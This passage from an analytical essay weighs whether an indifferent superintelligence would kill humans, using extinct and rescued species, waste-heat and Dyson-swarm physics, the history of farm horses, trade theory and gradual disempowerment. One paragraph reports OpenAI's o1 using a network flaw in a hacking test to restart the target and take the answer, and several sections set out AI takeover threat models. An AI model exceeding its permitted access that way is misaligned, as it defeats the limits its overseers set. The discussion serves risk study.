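The estimate rests on the judgement of experts who all co-wrote the paper. Many of them work for conservation organisations and may have overrated their own field's work. But the method also leaves out species that conservation kept from getting so close to extinction, as well as all plants, fish and insects. Some of the extinctions counted as prevented may only have been postponed. The total includes the vaquita, a small porpoise in the Gulf of California that drowns in fishing nets much as the baiji did. Mexico banned the nets as an emergency measure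 in May 2015, but illegal fishing continued, and by the summer of 2018 fewer than 19 vaquitas were left, as *Decline towards extinction of Mexico's vaquita porpoise* reports.

The figures support the claim that species in the way of human activity often need active protection to survive. But they cover only species already close to extinction, so we can't infer from them what usually happens to a species that people ignore.

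### The gorilla problem

According to Envisioning's *Gorilla Problem*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, popularised a comparison of this kind as "the gorilla problem". Campanella (2024) writes that around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the line that led to humans. Humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world. The fate of gorillas now depends on what humans decide, and people who build machines more intelligent than themselves may end up in the same position.

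The comparison with gorillas is about who has control, and gorillas are still alive. When a species loses control, its fate depends on what the stronger party wants or overlooks. The Yangtze river dolphin went extinct, while people captured the California condor and rescued it from extinction.

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, cites Joe Carlsmith's objection that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Greater intelligence evidently doesn't give a species that control unless it also brings the ability to reshape the places where other species live. Carlsmith's objection is therefore a reason to doubt that intelligence alone would give an AI the power that the argument about indifference assumes.

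Freitas-Groff also quantified the comparison using extinction rates. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out in the millennia after humans reached them, and he uses a projection that 16% of mammal species will be extinct within a century. He divides such figures by the number of great ape species, or of all primate species, reasoning that the other clever animals have not driven any species to extinction. Dividing by the eight great ape species reduces the megafauna figure from 50% to about 6%.

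This last step is hard to accept for a superintelligence, because it treats a new, more intelligent agent as no more likely to resemble humans than orangutans, although the worry is about an agent more powerful than humans. Freitas-Groff himself leans towards thinking the animal figures are too low. After averaging them with very different comparisons, such as past inventions and natural hazards, he puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 at roughly 0.03% to 4%, and expects AI to control 16% to 26% of the resources people now have. He calls the exercise rough, but like the gorilla story, it suggests that the weaker party is much more likely to lose control than to die out.

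### Why some species do well without help

Wild pigs appear to be multiplying and spreading in California, even though people hunt and cull them. Rats and pigeons live in cities where most people would prefer them gone. So a species can survive human indifference, and sometimes hostility. Whether humans could survive a superintelligence's indifference depends partly on which of these animals they most resemble.

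A wide range helps protect a species only if part of it is beyond the reach of whatever is doing the harm. Of the 32 bird species that Bolam and colleagues thought conservation had probably saved, 65% live only on islands, and invasive species, such as the rats and cats that people bring with them, threatened 78%. A bird on one small island has nowhere to go when rats arrive. Humans live on every continent and in almost every climate, which protects them well against any local danger. But the baiji had some 1,700 kilometres of river, and its numbers fell along nearly all of that stretch because the boats and nets were everywhere too.

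A species' risk also depends on how much its habitat overlaps with the places the stronger party uses. People hardly affect microbes deep in the rock, but the baiji lived in a shipping lane. Humans would be at high risk, at least at first, because an AI's data centres, power stations and mines would compete with homes and farms for land, water and electricity. The overlap would shrink if the AI moved its industry elsewhere.

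Pigs and rats benefit from eating much the same food as people, because they can live off crops and rubbish. People seem unlikely to survive for long on an AI's leftovers in the same way, because machines don't eat or breathe. In an economy run for machines, there would be no reason to produce food or keep the air breathable unless people were still useful to it, as horses once were to their owners.

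Fast change is hardest on animals that breed slowly. Condors can't replace their losses as quickly as wild pigs can, and neither could many of the largest mammals that vanished after humans arrived. Humans are also large and slow to breed. They can adapt instead by changing their habits and tools, but a superintelligence would be better at that.

Unlike all these animals, humans can act before the stronger party exists, which is a large advantage. The ancestors of gorillas had no say in whether humans evolved or what humans would want. People are building the AI systems, so they can try to choose what those systems value, or decide not to build the most dangerous ones. Freitas-Groff gives the chance to design the AI as a reason the animal figures might be too high.

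Acting early also matters more for humans than it did for condors. Only 27 condors were left when the last wild one went into captivity, and the species could still recover because some humans had decided to help. A superintelligence that gave human survival no weight would have no reason to rescue the last few people for their own sake. The baiji researcher Sam Turvey blames "unforgivable delays in action" for the loss of the dolphin. The people who delayed still had the power to act as long as any dolphins were left, but people who waited until an indifferent superintelligence was in control might have lost that power.

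## Waste heat and blocked sunlight: how large-scale industry could make Earth uninhabitable

A very large industry could make the Earth unlivable for people, as boats and nets made the Yangtze unlivable for its dolphins. It could make the planet too hot or block the sunlight that crops need, without any machine coming near a human. We can use physics to estimate roughly how large the industry would have to be, so this part of the argument about indifference is easier to check than most.

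### How much heat the Earth can get rid of

Almost all the energy people use eventually turns into heat. A computer converts nearly all its electricity into heat, and the energy that moves a car ends up heating its brakes, its tyres and the air. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, so if machines give off extra heat, the temperature rises until the planet loses heat as fast as it gains it.

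In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) worked out how waste heat would affect an Earth-like planet if a civilisation's energy use kept growing. They were mainly interested in how long alien civilisations might last, but the same physics applies to an AI's factories.

Sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts to each square metre that faces the Sun directly. The average over the whole globe, including the night side, is 340 watts per square metre. The Earth reflects about 30% of this and absorbs the rest, roughly 238 watts per square metre, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts in total.

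The heat that a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, measured in kelvins (degrees Celsius above absolute zero):

radiated watts per square metre = σT⁴, where σ = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸

Setting this equal to 238 gives a temperature of 255 K (−18 °C), which is how warm the Earth looks from space. The ground is warmer, about 288 K (15 °C) on average, because the atmosphere traps some of the outgoing heat.

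Now suppose that machines add heat equal to a fraction x of what the Earth absorbs from the Sun. The new temperature is

T = 255 × (1 + x)^¼

Extra heat of 1% warms the planet by about 0.6 °C, 10% warms it by about 6 °C, and 100% by about 48 °C.

People currently use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Balbi and Lingam compare this with 2.7 watts per square metre from the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air. Waste heat is therefore a trivial part of today's global warming. Energy use would have to grow sixtyfold to reach the 1% level, which takes only about six doublings. The 10% level takes about nine doublings and the 100% level about thirteen.

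These temperatures are probably too low because the calculation leaves out feedbacks. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Balbi and Lingam apply the same ratio to the ground temperature of 288 K, which gives slightly more warming. They also checked their formula against an earlier study's climate simulations of industrial regions in 2100. The formula gave 0.36 °C of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

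They also collected danger levels from other research. A rapid rise of 6 °C might collapse the world's ecosystems. At 12 °C, large parts of the Earth would be too hot for humans and most other mammals, whose bodies could no longer shed heat. At about 42 °C, the planet would start losing its water to space. By their formula, these rises would take about 9%, 18% and 72% extra heat, or nine, ten and twelve doublings from today.

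A 6 °C rise would be a catastrophe, but it probably wouldn't kill everyone, since people in cold regions might survive. The argument about extinction depends on greater warming. An industry that had already grown five-hundredfold would need only three more doublings to go from wrecking ecosystems to drying out the oceans.

### How quickly industry could grow

Physics and current energy use determine the number of doublings, and the growth rate determines how long they take. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) reports that world energy use has grown by about 2.1% a year since 1964, while data centres' electricity use has lately grown by about 15% a year. The table applies similar rates to all the world's energy use and adds a hypothetical economy that doubles every year.

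| Extra heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks | Years at 2% growth | Years at 15% growth | Years if energy use doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 °C | 210 | 30 | 6 |
| 10% | 6 °C | 320 | 45 | 9 |
| 100% | 48 °C | 440 | 60 | 13 |

Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. In 1969 the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko, whom Balbi and Lingam quote, wrote that if energy use kept growing at the same rate, the heat humans produce would rival the heat Earth receives from the Sun in less than two hundred years. Energy use would have had to grow around 5% a year for that to happen, but it has grown less than half as fast.

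Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works for the rocket company Blue Origin, calculate that the Earth would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years if all energy use grew at the data centres' rate of 15% a year. In 2024 data centres used only 1.5% of the world's electricity, or roughly 50 billion watts. (Nachtrieb and Smith call this AI's share, although their chart covers data centres in general.) If data centres alone kept growing at 15%, their heat would reach the 1% level in about 70 years and the 10% level in about 85.

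The calculation also errs in the other direction. It starts the Earth at 255 K, although the ground is already at 288 K, so it overstates the heat needed to boil water there. Correcting this brings the date forward by about five years. In either case, people would die well before the oceans boiled.

Data centres may not keep growing at 15% for even a couple of decades. Nachtrieb and Smith mention that high electricity prices, more efficient computers and a shortage of human writing to train on could slow growth. On the podcast The Great Simplification in November 2025, Nate Soares said that running today's AI takes as much electricity as a city, while a person uses about as much power as a large light bulb. So AI could become far more efficient. But if total energy use keeps rising, efficiency only postpones the heat limit. Cutting the heat from every machine by a factor of ten would let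 the number of machines double a little over three more times before reaching the same limit.

A superintelligence might be able to make industry grow faster than it ever has. Human economies can't expand much faster than people can train workers and build things. If robots could mine metal, build factories and make more robots, the workforce would grow along with the rest of industry. Soares says AI companies already talk about automated factories of this kind. The podcast's host, Nate Hagens, doubted that machines could soon take over the millions of specialised tasks in the world economy, and pointed out that AI depends on fragile supply chains. Soares agreed it would take some time, but noted that computers can run much faster than human brains.

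Nobody knows how quickly such an industry could copy itself. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a 1980 design by Robert Freitas for a space probe that builds copies of itself. Each copy would take 500 years, largely because the probe would collect fuel slowly, so six doublings would take 3,000 years. Some living things copy themselves much faster. Some bacteria divide in under an hour, for example, though they don't make steel. The paper also describes an acorn as a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for making more acorns, but an oak usually takes decades to produce any.

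The growth rate determines how long people would have to react. If industry grew 2% a year, going from the 1% level to the 10% level would take about a century. If it doubled every year, that would take about three years, and people would be facing an AI they could not stop.

### Whether an AI would stop in time

Balbi and Lingam see three possible futures for a civilisation whose energy use keeps growing on one planet: it can overheat and die, stop growing, or move some of its industry into space. A human civilisation has a strong reason to avoid overheating because its people have to live in the heat, but an AI's machines might keep working at temperatures that kill people.

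Heat would still cost the AI something. Computers need cooling, and power stations that run on heat work better in cool surroundings. The best efficiency they can reach is

1 − (temperature of the surroundings ÷ temperature of the heat source)

with both temperatures in kelvins. For a heat source at 600 K, this gives 52% when the surroundings are at 288 K. If the surroundings were 48 degrees hotter, it would give 44%. Warming that would kill almost everyone would therefore reduce the station's greatest possible output by about 15%. The AI could make up the loss by building more stations.

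Solar panels on the ground would cause less warming than nuclear power, because they mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. But dark panels absorb some light that the ground would have reflected. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, perfectly black panels would add heat equal to about 30% of the power they collect. The Earth's surface area also limits how much power panels can supply. Covering the entire Earth with perfect panels would yield 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, about thirteen doublings above present use. It would also warm the planet by around 24 °C and leave no light for plants.

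Nuclear fusion has no such shortage of fuel. Seawater contains so much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, that by Nachtrieb and Smith's figures it would last almost 150 years even if all energy use grew by 15% a year. The Earth would overheat in less than half that time. But in their simulation, energy use on Earth keeps rising until the deuterium runs out in 2200, apparently without accounting for the effects of the heat.

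An AI could keep the Earth's temperature steady despite the heat from its machines by blocking some sunlight with reflective particles in the air or screens in space. A society that cared about its crops might accept a little shade, but an AI indifferent to people could keep adding machines and blocking more sunlight to offset their heat until there wasn't enough light left to grow food.

The heat limit is also a reason for industry to leave Earth, because machines in space can spread out and radiate heat from a much larger area. Companies are already planning data centres in orbit, and SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a large group of them. Many people find this reassuring, and they could be right that most industry will eventually be in space.

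An AI would move its industry into space when staying on Earth took more resources than leaving, which might happen only after Earth had become too hot for people. It would probably also need many mines, factories and launch sites on Earth before it could build much anywhere else. Once its machines were in space, they could block sunlight from reaching Earth.

### Enclosing the Sun

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, nearly 20 trillion times as much power as people use. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilisation whose energy needs kept growing might surround its star with collectors. He imagined spreading the mass of Jupiter into a shell 2 to 3 metres thick, according to *Making Habitable Worlds* (2023). *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) notes that he never meant a rigid ball. The usual modern version is a Dyson swarm, a very large set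 of separate collectors that orbit the Sun and capture much of its light.

Armstrong and Sandberg worked out how to build a Dyson swarm. They wanted to show how easily a civilisation could spread to other galaxies, and the swarm would power the launch of the probes. In their design, machines mine Mercury, turn the material into solar collectors and launch these into orbit around the Sun. The collectors send power back to Mercury, which lets the machines mine faster and build more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that this cycle would use up the planet in 31 years, with most of the material leaving in the last four.

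People on Earth might notice very little for most of that time. If the swarm doubled at regular intervals, it would block less than 1% of the Sun's light seven doublings before completion, and half of it one doubling before completion.

Soares's version of this story ends with the Earth freezing, which would happen if the swarm sent most of its heat away from the Earth. Loeb (2023) explains in *Interstellar Objects From Broken Dyson Spheres* that a Dyson sphere would give off infrared radiation to balance the heat from the sunlight falling on it. If this radiation spread out evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much energy as it does now.

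People would run out of food in both cases. Plants use light with wavelengths of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres, so they couldn't live on any amount of the radiation from Dyson's shell, which he expected to have a wavelength of around 10 micrometres.

A swarm farther from the Sun than the Earth would not block the planet's sunlight, but it could overheat the planet. A complete swarm at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, equally warm on both sides, would shine about 340 watts of infrared on every square metre of the Earth, more than the planet now absorbs from the Sun. To prevent this, the collectors would have to send their heat outwards.

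A swarm may also be impossible, or take far longer than 31 years. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task. They say it is fairly easy to show that a machine is compatible with known physics, but much harder to estimate when or whether anyone could build it. They think AI and self-copying machines will plausibly be available sometime in the next few millennia, and their 31 years would begin only after that.

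Waste heat would also be a problem on Mercury. Lifting all of the planet's material out of its gravity takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If the machines did most of that work in four years and only 1% of the energy became heat at the surface, the same radiation law gives a surface temperature of about 2,400 K, hot enough to melt rock. So the 31-year schedule looks doubtful unless the launchers waste almost no energy.

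However, an AI wouldn't need all of Mercury. Mirrors weighing 10 grams per square metre could surround the Sun at Mercury's distance using about a thousandth of the planet's mass, with far less heat to get rid of. Overheating is a problem for a plan that uses the whole planet, but it doesn't show that a swarm is impossible.

Astronomers have looked for the infrared glow of Dyson spheres around other stars, and Loeb reports that they have found only natural dust. This may be because the spheres are very hard to build, or because there is nobody nearby to build them.

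These doubts don't affect the waste heat calculation, which doesn't depend on a swarm. An AI could overheat the Earth by building enough power stations and factories on the ground, many of them similar to ones people already build.

### The cost of leaving the Earth its sunlight

If an AI did build a swarm, it could leave a gap for the Earth. To see how much energy it would give up, compare the Earth's disc, which has an area of πR², with a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance, which has an area of 4πd². The Earth's share of the sunlight is

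πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)² = (6,370 km ÷ 299 million km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or a little under half a billionth.

Yudkowsky uses this number in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. He compares asking a superintelligence for Earth's sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send $77 to everyone who wants it.

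The number is right for the light that lands on the Earth, but the gap in the swarm would have to be much bigger than that. The Sun is about 1.4 million kilometres across, and light reaches the Earth from every part of its disc. To leave the Earth fully lit, collectors would have to keep clear of every straight line between the two. Together these lines fill a cone that narrows from the width of the Sun to the width of the Earth. Mercury's average distance is 38.7% of the way along it, where the cone has a radius of

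0.613 × 696,000 km + 0.387 × 6,370 km ≈ 429,000 km

A round gap of this size, in a sphere with a radius of 57.9 million kilometres, takes up about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere's surface, which is 30,000 times the Earth's share of the light. In the Arnault comparison, the request rises from $77 to about $2.3 million.

The gap would also have to follow the Earth around the Sun. An empty belt around the sphere would not have to move, but it would take up about 0.7% of the sphere, equivalent to $1.3 billion of Arnault's money. Treating the Sun as a point gives fractions that are far too small, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sphere for the moving gap and 4 × 10⁻⁵ for the belt.

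Collectors in ordinary orbits couldn't keep such a belt empty anyway, because every orbit around the Sun either crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit or lies in it. They could instead turn edge-on, like slats in a blind, to let light through as they pass between the Sun and the Earth. Each collector would lose only a small part of its working time, so the total energy lost would be close to that lost with the moving gap.

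Most of the light that came through the gap would miss the Earth, and collectors farther out could catch it. With enough of them, the AI's loss of light would fall back towards 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, although it would have to build and steer the extra collectors. So $77 is close to the least that an AI could give up, and it would lose more with a simpler design that was easier to build. All these figures are small compared with what the AI would have left. People disagree about whether an AI with a trace of concern for humans would accept the loss, but an AI that gave them no weight at all wouldn't give up even the $77.

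### "Space is large"

Yudkowsky was answering "effective accelerationists", people who want AI development to go faster. He says they commonly claim that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. In his view, the size of the solar system means an AI would lose little by sparing the Earth, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to do so. He accepts that Arnault gives money to things he cares about. But someone who gave away $170 billion at random, $77 at a time, would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, far fewer than the number of possible things to spend $77 on.

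If an AI did want people to live, he adds, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use around 800 billion watts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing their food in fields takes far more light.

An AI might also want only a few billion watts, far less than the Sun's whole output, and so never overheat the Earth or block its sunlight. Yudkowsky's simplest reply is that if a company built an AI that ran off to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He expects companies to keep building AIs that work hard at difficult problems, because those are the profitable ones.

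He also thinks that contentment might not last. A lazy AI could decide that the easiest way to get something done was to build a hard-working one. And an AI with a hundred wants might satisfy ninety-nine of them but still want the rest of the Sun's light, because more energy would always help with the last one.

The MIRI post cites a hacking test of OpenAI's o1 as evidence that AIs already work this way. Because of a fault in the test, the program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model searched the network, found another flaw, and used it to start a new copy of the program and get the answer from it. The test shows that a trained system can be very persistent at a task, but not that it would go on collecting energy once the task was done. The claim that a persistent system would want a whole star's energy is still a prediction, and people who doubt it have a reasonable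 case.

The size of space offers even less reassurance about the period before an AI has left the Earth, where its first power stations and factories would be. The $77 figure assumes an AI that already has a swarm around the Sun. By contrast, an AI still confined to the Earth would have to give up 99% of the power it could have at the 100% level to keep its extra heat below the 1% level, which would limit its energy use to about sixty times what people use today. The sacrifice needed to spare people would become small only after the AI had moved most of its industry off the planet, and by then they might already be dead.

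## Horses after the motor car: whether being useful would protect people

An AI with no concern for people might still keep them alive if they were useful to it. American farmers fed their horses whether or not they liked them, because the horses pulled the ploughs. Then tractors, cars and trucks took over the horses' work.

### What happened to America's working horses

The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). Horses disappeared from the cities first. The number living outside farms fell from about 2.1 million in 1920 to 380,000 in 1925. The decline on farms took around forty years. In the table below, the animal numbers up to 1950 come from *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, and the other figures come from Olmstead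 and Rhode.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 88% |
| 1960 | under 3 million | 97% |

Horses could still plough as well as before, but tractors did it faster and for less money. Csorba cites a 1943 study in the South in which farmers who used tractors instead of mules cut the running costs of some jobs by up to half. For decades many farmers used both, and in 1940 about four-fifths of the farms with a tractor also had horses or mules. By 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still worked their animals used them on fewer than ten days a year.

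Horses also took up land. A grown farm horse ate the crops from about three acres a year. In 1915 horses and mules ate the produce of 93 million acres, roughly a quarter of the cropland Americans harvested. By 1960 they needed only 5 million acres, and farmers had switched most of the rest to growing food and fibre for people.

Many of the horses that Yudkowsky describes as going to glue factories became pet food. In 1952, the peak year, inspected slaughterhouses turned more than 357,000 horses and mules into animal food, mostly for dogs and cats. From 1948 to 1958, the number slaughtered this way was about 40% of the fall in the number on farms. In 1940 it was only 6%, so the earlier decline was probably mainly due to farmers breeding fewer foals to replace the horses that died. A population can shrink a long way through falling births, without a campaign of killing.

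The United States now has about 6.65 million horses, according to the American Horse Council's *Economic impact study*, and few of them work on farms. The council's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) estimates that Maryland households own 92,749 horses, of which only 3,133 do traditional work. Owners keep most of the others for racing, competitions and riding. According to the study, the industry has survived partly because horses "tug at the human heart".

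Horses have benefited from people's affection, but this depends on what people can afford. New registrations of foals in eleven American breeds fell by 55% between 2001 and 2022, and much of the drop came after the 2008 financial crisis. Soares accepts in *But why would the AI kill us?* that horses are still around because some people like them. An AI that liked having people around might keep them for the same reason, but it would not be indifferent to them.

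### Comparative advantage

Many people expect humans to do better than horses because humans can trade. Under the law of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky's post for MIRI illustrates this with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, which each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

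| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at both jobs, but its lead is bigger in buns. Its workers could make 2.25 buns in the time they take to make one hot dog, while Sylvania's could make 1.5. Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns for a hot dog therefore suits both countries.

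Suppose the two countries agree on a price of 2 buns per hot dog. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, which takes 16 + 9 = 25 hours. Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours. Freedonia then trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, leaving each country with 30 buns and 30 hot dogs.

Both countries would still gain from trade if Freedonia were much further ahead, but Freedonia's gain could be tiny. If its workers were a thousand times faster at both jobs, they would need 94 seconds without trade and 90 seconds with it. Sylvania would still save five hours, but Freedonia would save less than four seconds and wouldn't bother to trade if arranging the deal took longer than that.

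Yudkowsky mainly objects that the calculation assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. It compares trading with Sylvania to leaving Sylvania alone, and leaves out the possibility of Freedonia taking Sylvania's land and using it for something else.

Suppose a hectare grows enough food for one worker, whose labour is worth $10,000 a year to the landowner after other costs. Suppose also that the landowner could earn $30,000 a year by covering the hectare with solar panels. Employing the worker is better for the landowner than leaving the field empty, so there is a gain from trade. But the landowner would earn more by replacing the worker with panels. This could happen legally, because a worker whose labour is worth $10,000 a year can't outbid a solar company for the field.

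The worker is much better off if they own the field and others respect that. They can then rent it out for up to $30,000 and buy food from somewhere else, provided somebody still grows it and the price hasn't risen too far. In this example the worker survives by owning something valuable, and the value of their labour hardly matters.

Yudkowsky's historical example is the European conquest of the Americas. Trade with Native Americans could benefit both sides, but Europeans could often gain more by taking the land. He wishes trade were always more profitable than theft, but he sees nothing in the mathematics that guarantees it.

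### Ants, bees and wolves

People who doubt that an AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this comparison is misleading because ants could do a lot of valuable work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops, or carrying glue into small cracks. Humans can't force them to do this work.

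Grace estimates the cost of hiring a million ants. They eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if they accepted sugar, and she allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging. Based on how quickly meat ants strip a carcass, she guesses that a colony this size could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria every day. Human cleaners in the United States cost about $35 an hour.

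In her view, the main reason humans don't hire ants is that they can't talk to them. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise. Even a simple agreement would help both sides. For example, people could leave a plate of honey in the garden if the ants stayed out of the house. Humans and AIs can already communicate, so this obstacle wouldn't stop them from trading.

This is a good reply to the claim that a large gap in power makes trade pointless, but it is less reassuring about how long the trade would last. Grace concedes that ants can do things humans can't, whereas AIs will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point. She expects people to remain useful for some niche tasks for a while, as farm horses did for decades. But farmers needed fewer horses for those tasks, so most of the horses were gone well before the work ended.

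Her point about moving out of the way is more promising, because it requires no skill. People could offer not to interfere with an AI if it left them alone, which would be worth something to an AI that saw them only as obstacles. But ants that leave a house can go to the garden. If the AI also wanted the place people would move to, it would have less reason to accept the offer.

Animals that can't make agreements sometimes get along because they are useful to each other. Ethiopian wolves walk among groups of gelada monkeys without attacking the young, which would be easy prey. One explanation is that the wolves find it easier to catch rodents near the monkeys, while the monkeys get some protection from other predators. Even a far more powerful party can benefit from a weaker one. Humans could kill a great many bees, but they protect them because bees pollinate crops.

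A superintelligence might find people useful in similar ways, or keep them in case they became useful later. It would also be better than humans at finding ways to avoid a conflict, so killing people wouldn't necessarily be the easier option, even with its greater power. This argument is reasonable for an AI that only wants to stop people from interfering. But an AI that wants the land and energy people use would have to give up those resources to leave people alone, however clever it is.

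The monkeys and the bees are also hard to replace, because a wolf can't build a device that flushes out rodents and farmers have no cheap substitute for bees. Soares argues that a capable enough AI would have substitutes for people. He thinks people keep cows partly because they don't yet know how to turn the same material into something more useful, and he expects the number of cows to collapse if laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply. In the same way, an AI that could rearrange the atoms in a human body into a better trading partner would do that instead of trading with the person. It might prefer a machine it didn't have to pay.

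Soares's version requires extremely advanced technology, but the basic argument doesn't. An AI could leave people's bodies alone and still use their farmland to power machines that did the same work. Until it could build such machines, it would have a reason to keep some people alive. An AI that still relied on humans to run mines and repair power lines, for example, would harm itself by killing them. Trade could therefore protect people for a time, and perhaps give them a chance to arrange some other protection. (The idea that distant aliens might pay an AI to spare humanity is a separate matter, since it doesn't depend on what humans can offer.)

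### Whether property law would protect people

Unlike horses, people own land, houses and shares, and some people hope that this would keep them alive even if no one needed their work. If many AIs had to do business with one another, they would want courts that enforced contracts and protected property. An AI that robbed humans might alarm the other AIs, since any of them could be the next victim. They might therefore respect human property to keep their own safe, and people could live on rent and dividends.

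This would be much more secure than relying on wages, but it depends on AIs being unable to protect one another's property without protecting everyone's. European courts protected Europeans' property from other Europeans while settlers took land from Native Americans. AIs that could tell humans from other AIs might make a similar distinction. And if a single AI were far more powerful than all the others, it wouldn't need the courts.

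The hope is more reasonable while humans still run the courts and the police and AIs are too weak to ignore them. The hope then depends on whether human institutions would keep protecting ordinary people they no longer needed.

### How people could lose their influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people might not stay useful. AI systems get better at one job after another, and companies and governments use them because they are cheaper or faster than people. Humans eventually lose influence over what happens to them. In this account, no AI seizes power, and none has to be a superintelligence with a plan. The indifference comes from the whole system, in which nobody has much reason to look after people.

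Kulveit and colleagues think that economies and governments mostly give people what they want for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also depend on human work, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If machines did the work, this second reason would disappear. People would also find it harder to steer deliberately, because actions such as strikes have little effect on a factory that doesn't employ anyone.

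Companies grow coffee and build houses because people have money to pay for them, and most people get that money by working. About 60% of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AIs did nearly all the work, wages would disappear, and companies would earn more by selling computing power and electricity to other companies than by selling groceries to people.

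A company that preferred human staff would lose business to one that didn't. People would also have less reason to spend years learning a skill if they expected an AI to have it soon, which would make them even easier to replace. The early signs might be misleading, because in a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as AI automates more tasks, then collapse before it has automated all of them.

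Governments have also needed people as educated workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that this need helped bring about public schooling and wider political rights. A government that got most of its money from taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Past governments have seized property, taken away rights and committed genocide. But they relied on people, so those that failed to meet people's basic needs tended to collapse eventually, whereas a government that ran on machines might survive.

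The argument about culture is similar. Ideas have so far needed human minds to spread, and an ideology that killed its followers usually died with them. If AIs wrote most of what people read, and read and repeated one another's work, a harmful idea could keep spreading after it had ruined the people who believed it. This argument is more speculative than the one about wages, because it is less clear which ideas AIs would favour.

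Kulveit and colleagues expect people to notice some of this and try to stop it. They think stopping it would be difficult because companies that profit from AI could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws could then make these companies richer. They also point out that making each AI do what its owner intends wouldn't be enough, because owners could still use their AIs to replace workers.

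### From losing influence to losing the means to live

People could lose influence without dying. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. In the first case, people might live comfortably on welfare payments or investments while nearly all economic activity served other purposes. In the second, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and companies stop maintaining the supply chains that bring people food, though entertainment and conversation might still be very cheap.

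The first case could turn into the second through prices. If people's share of all spending fell from 100% to 1% while the economy grew a thousandfold, they could buy ten times as many manufactured goods as before. But the amount of land on Earth would stay the same, and if AIs spent the same proportion of their money on it as people did, people could afford only about 1% of it. Those who already owned farmland could keep it if the government still protected their claim, but whether everyone else could eat would depend on the price of food.

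*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the same story as a chart that runs from capable AI, through widespread use and the loss of paid jobs, to people who can't afford to survive. It also suggests that, because no single AI causes the harm, preventing it would depend in large part on managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs by some means other than wages. A guaranteed income could meet those needs as long as people had enough political power to keep it.

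*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes more sharply between disempowerment and extinction. Humans could be numerous and prosperous but permanently disempowered, if they had lost their influence and had no realistic way to get it back. The paper adds that depending on AI doesn't necessarily lead to permanent disempowerment. This seems right, since people already depend on electricity grids and still decide how to run them. Depending on a system is much more dangerous when nobody running it needs the people who depend on it.

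### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh leave out reactions that would slow the process, such as political movements against AI. He finds that every feedback loop in both accounts makes matters worse. He thinks it unlikely that society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition, given how people have responded to earlier technologies.

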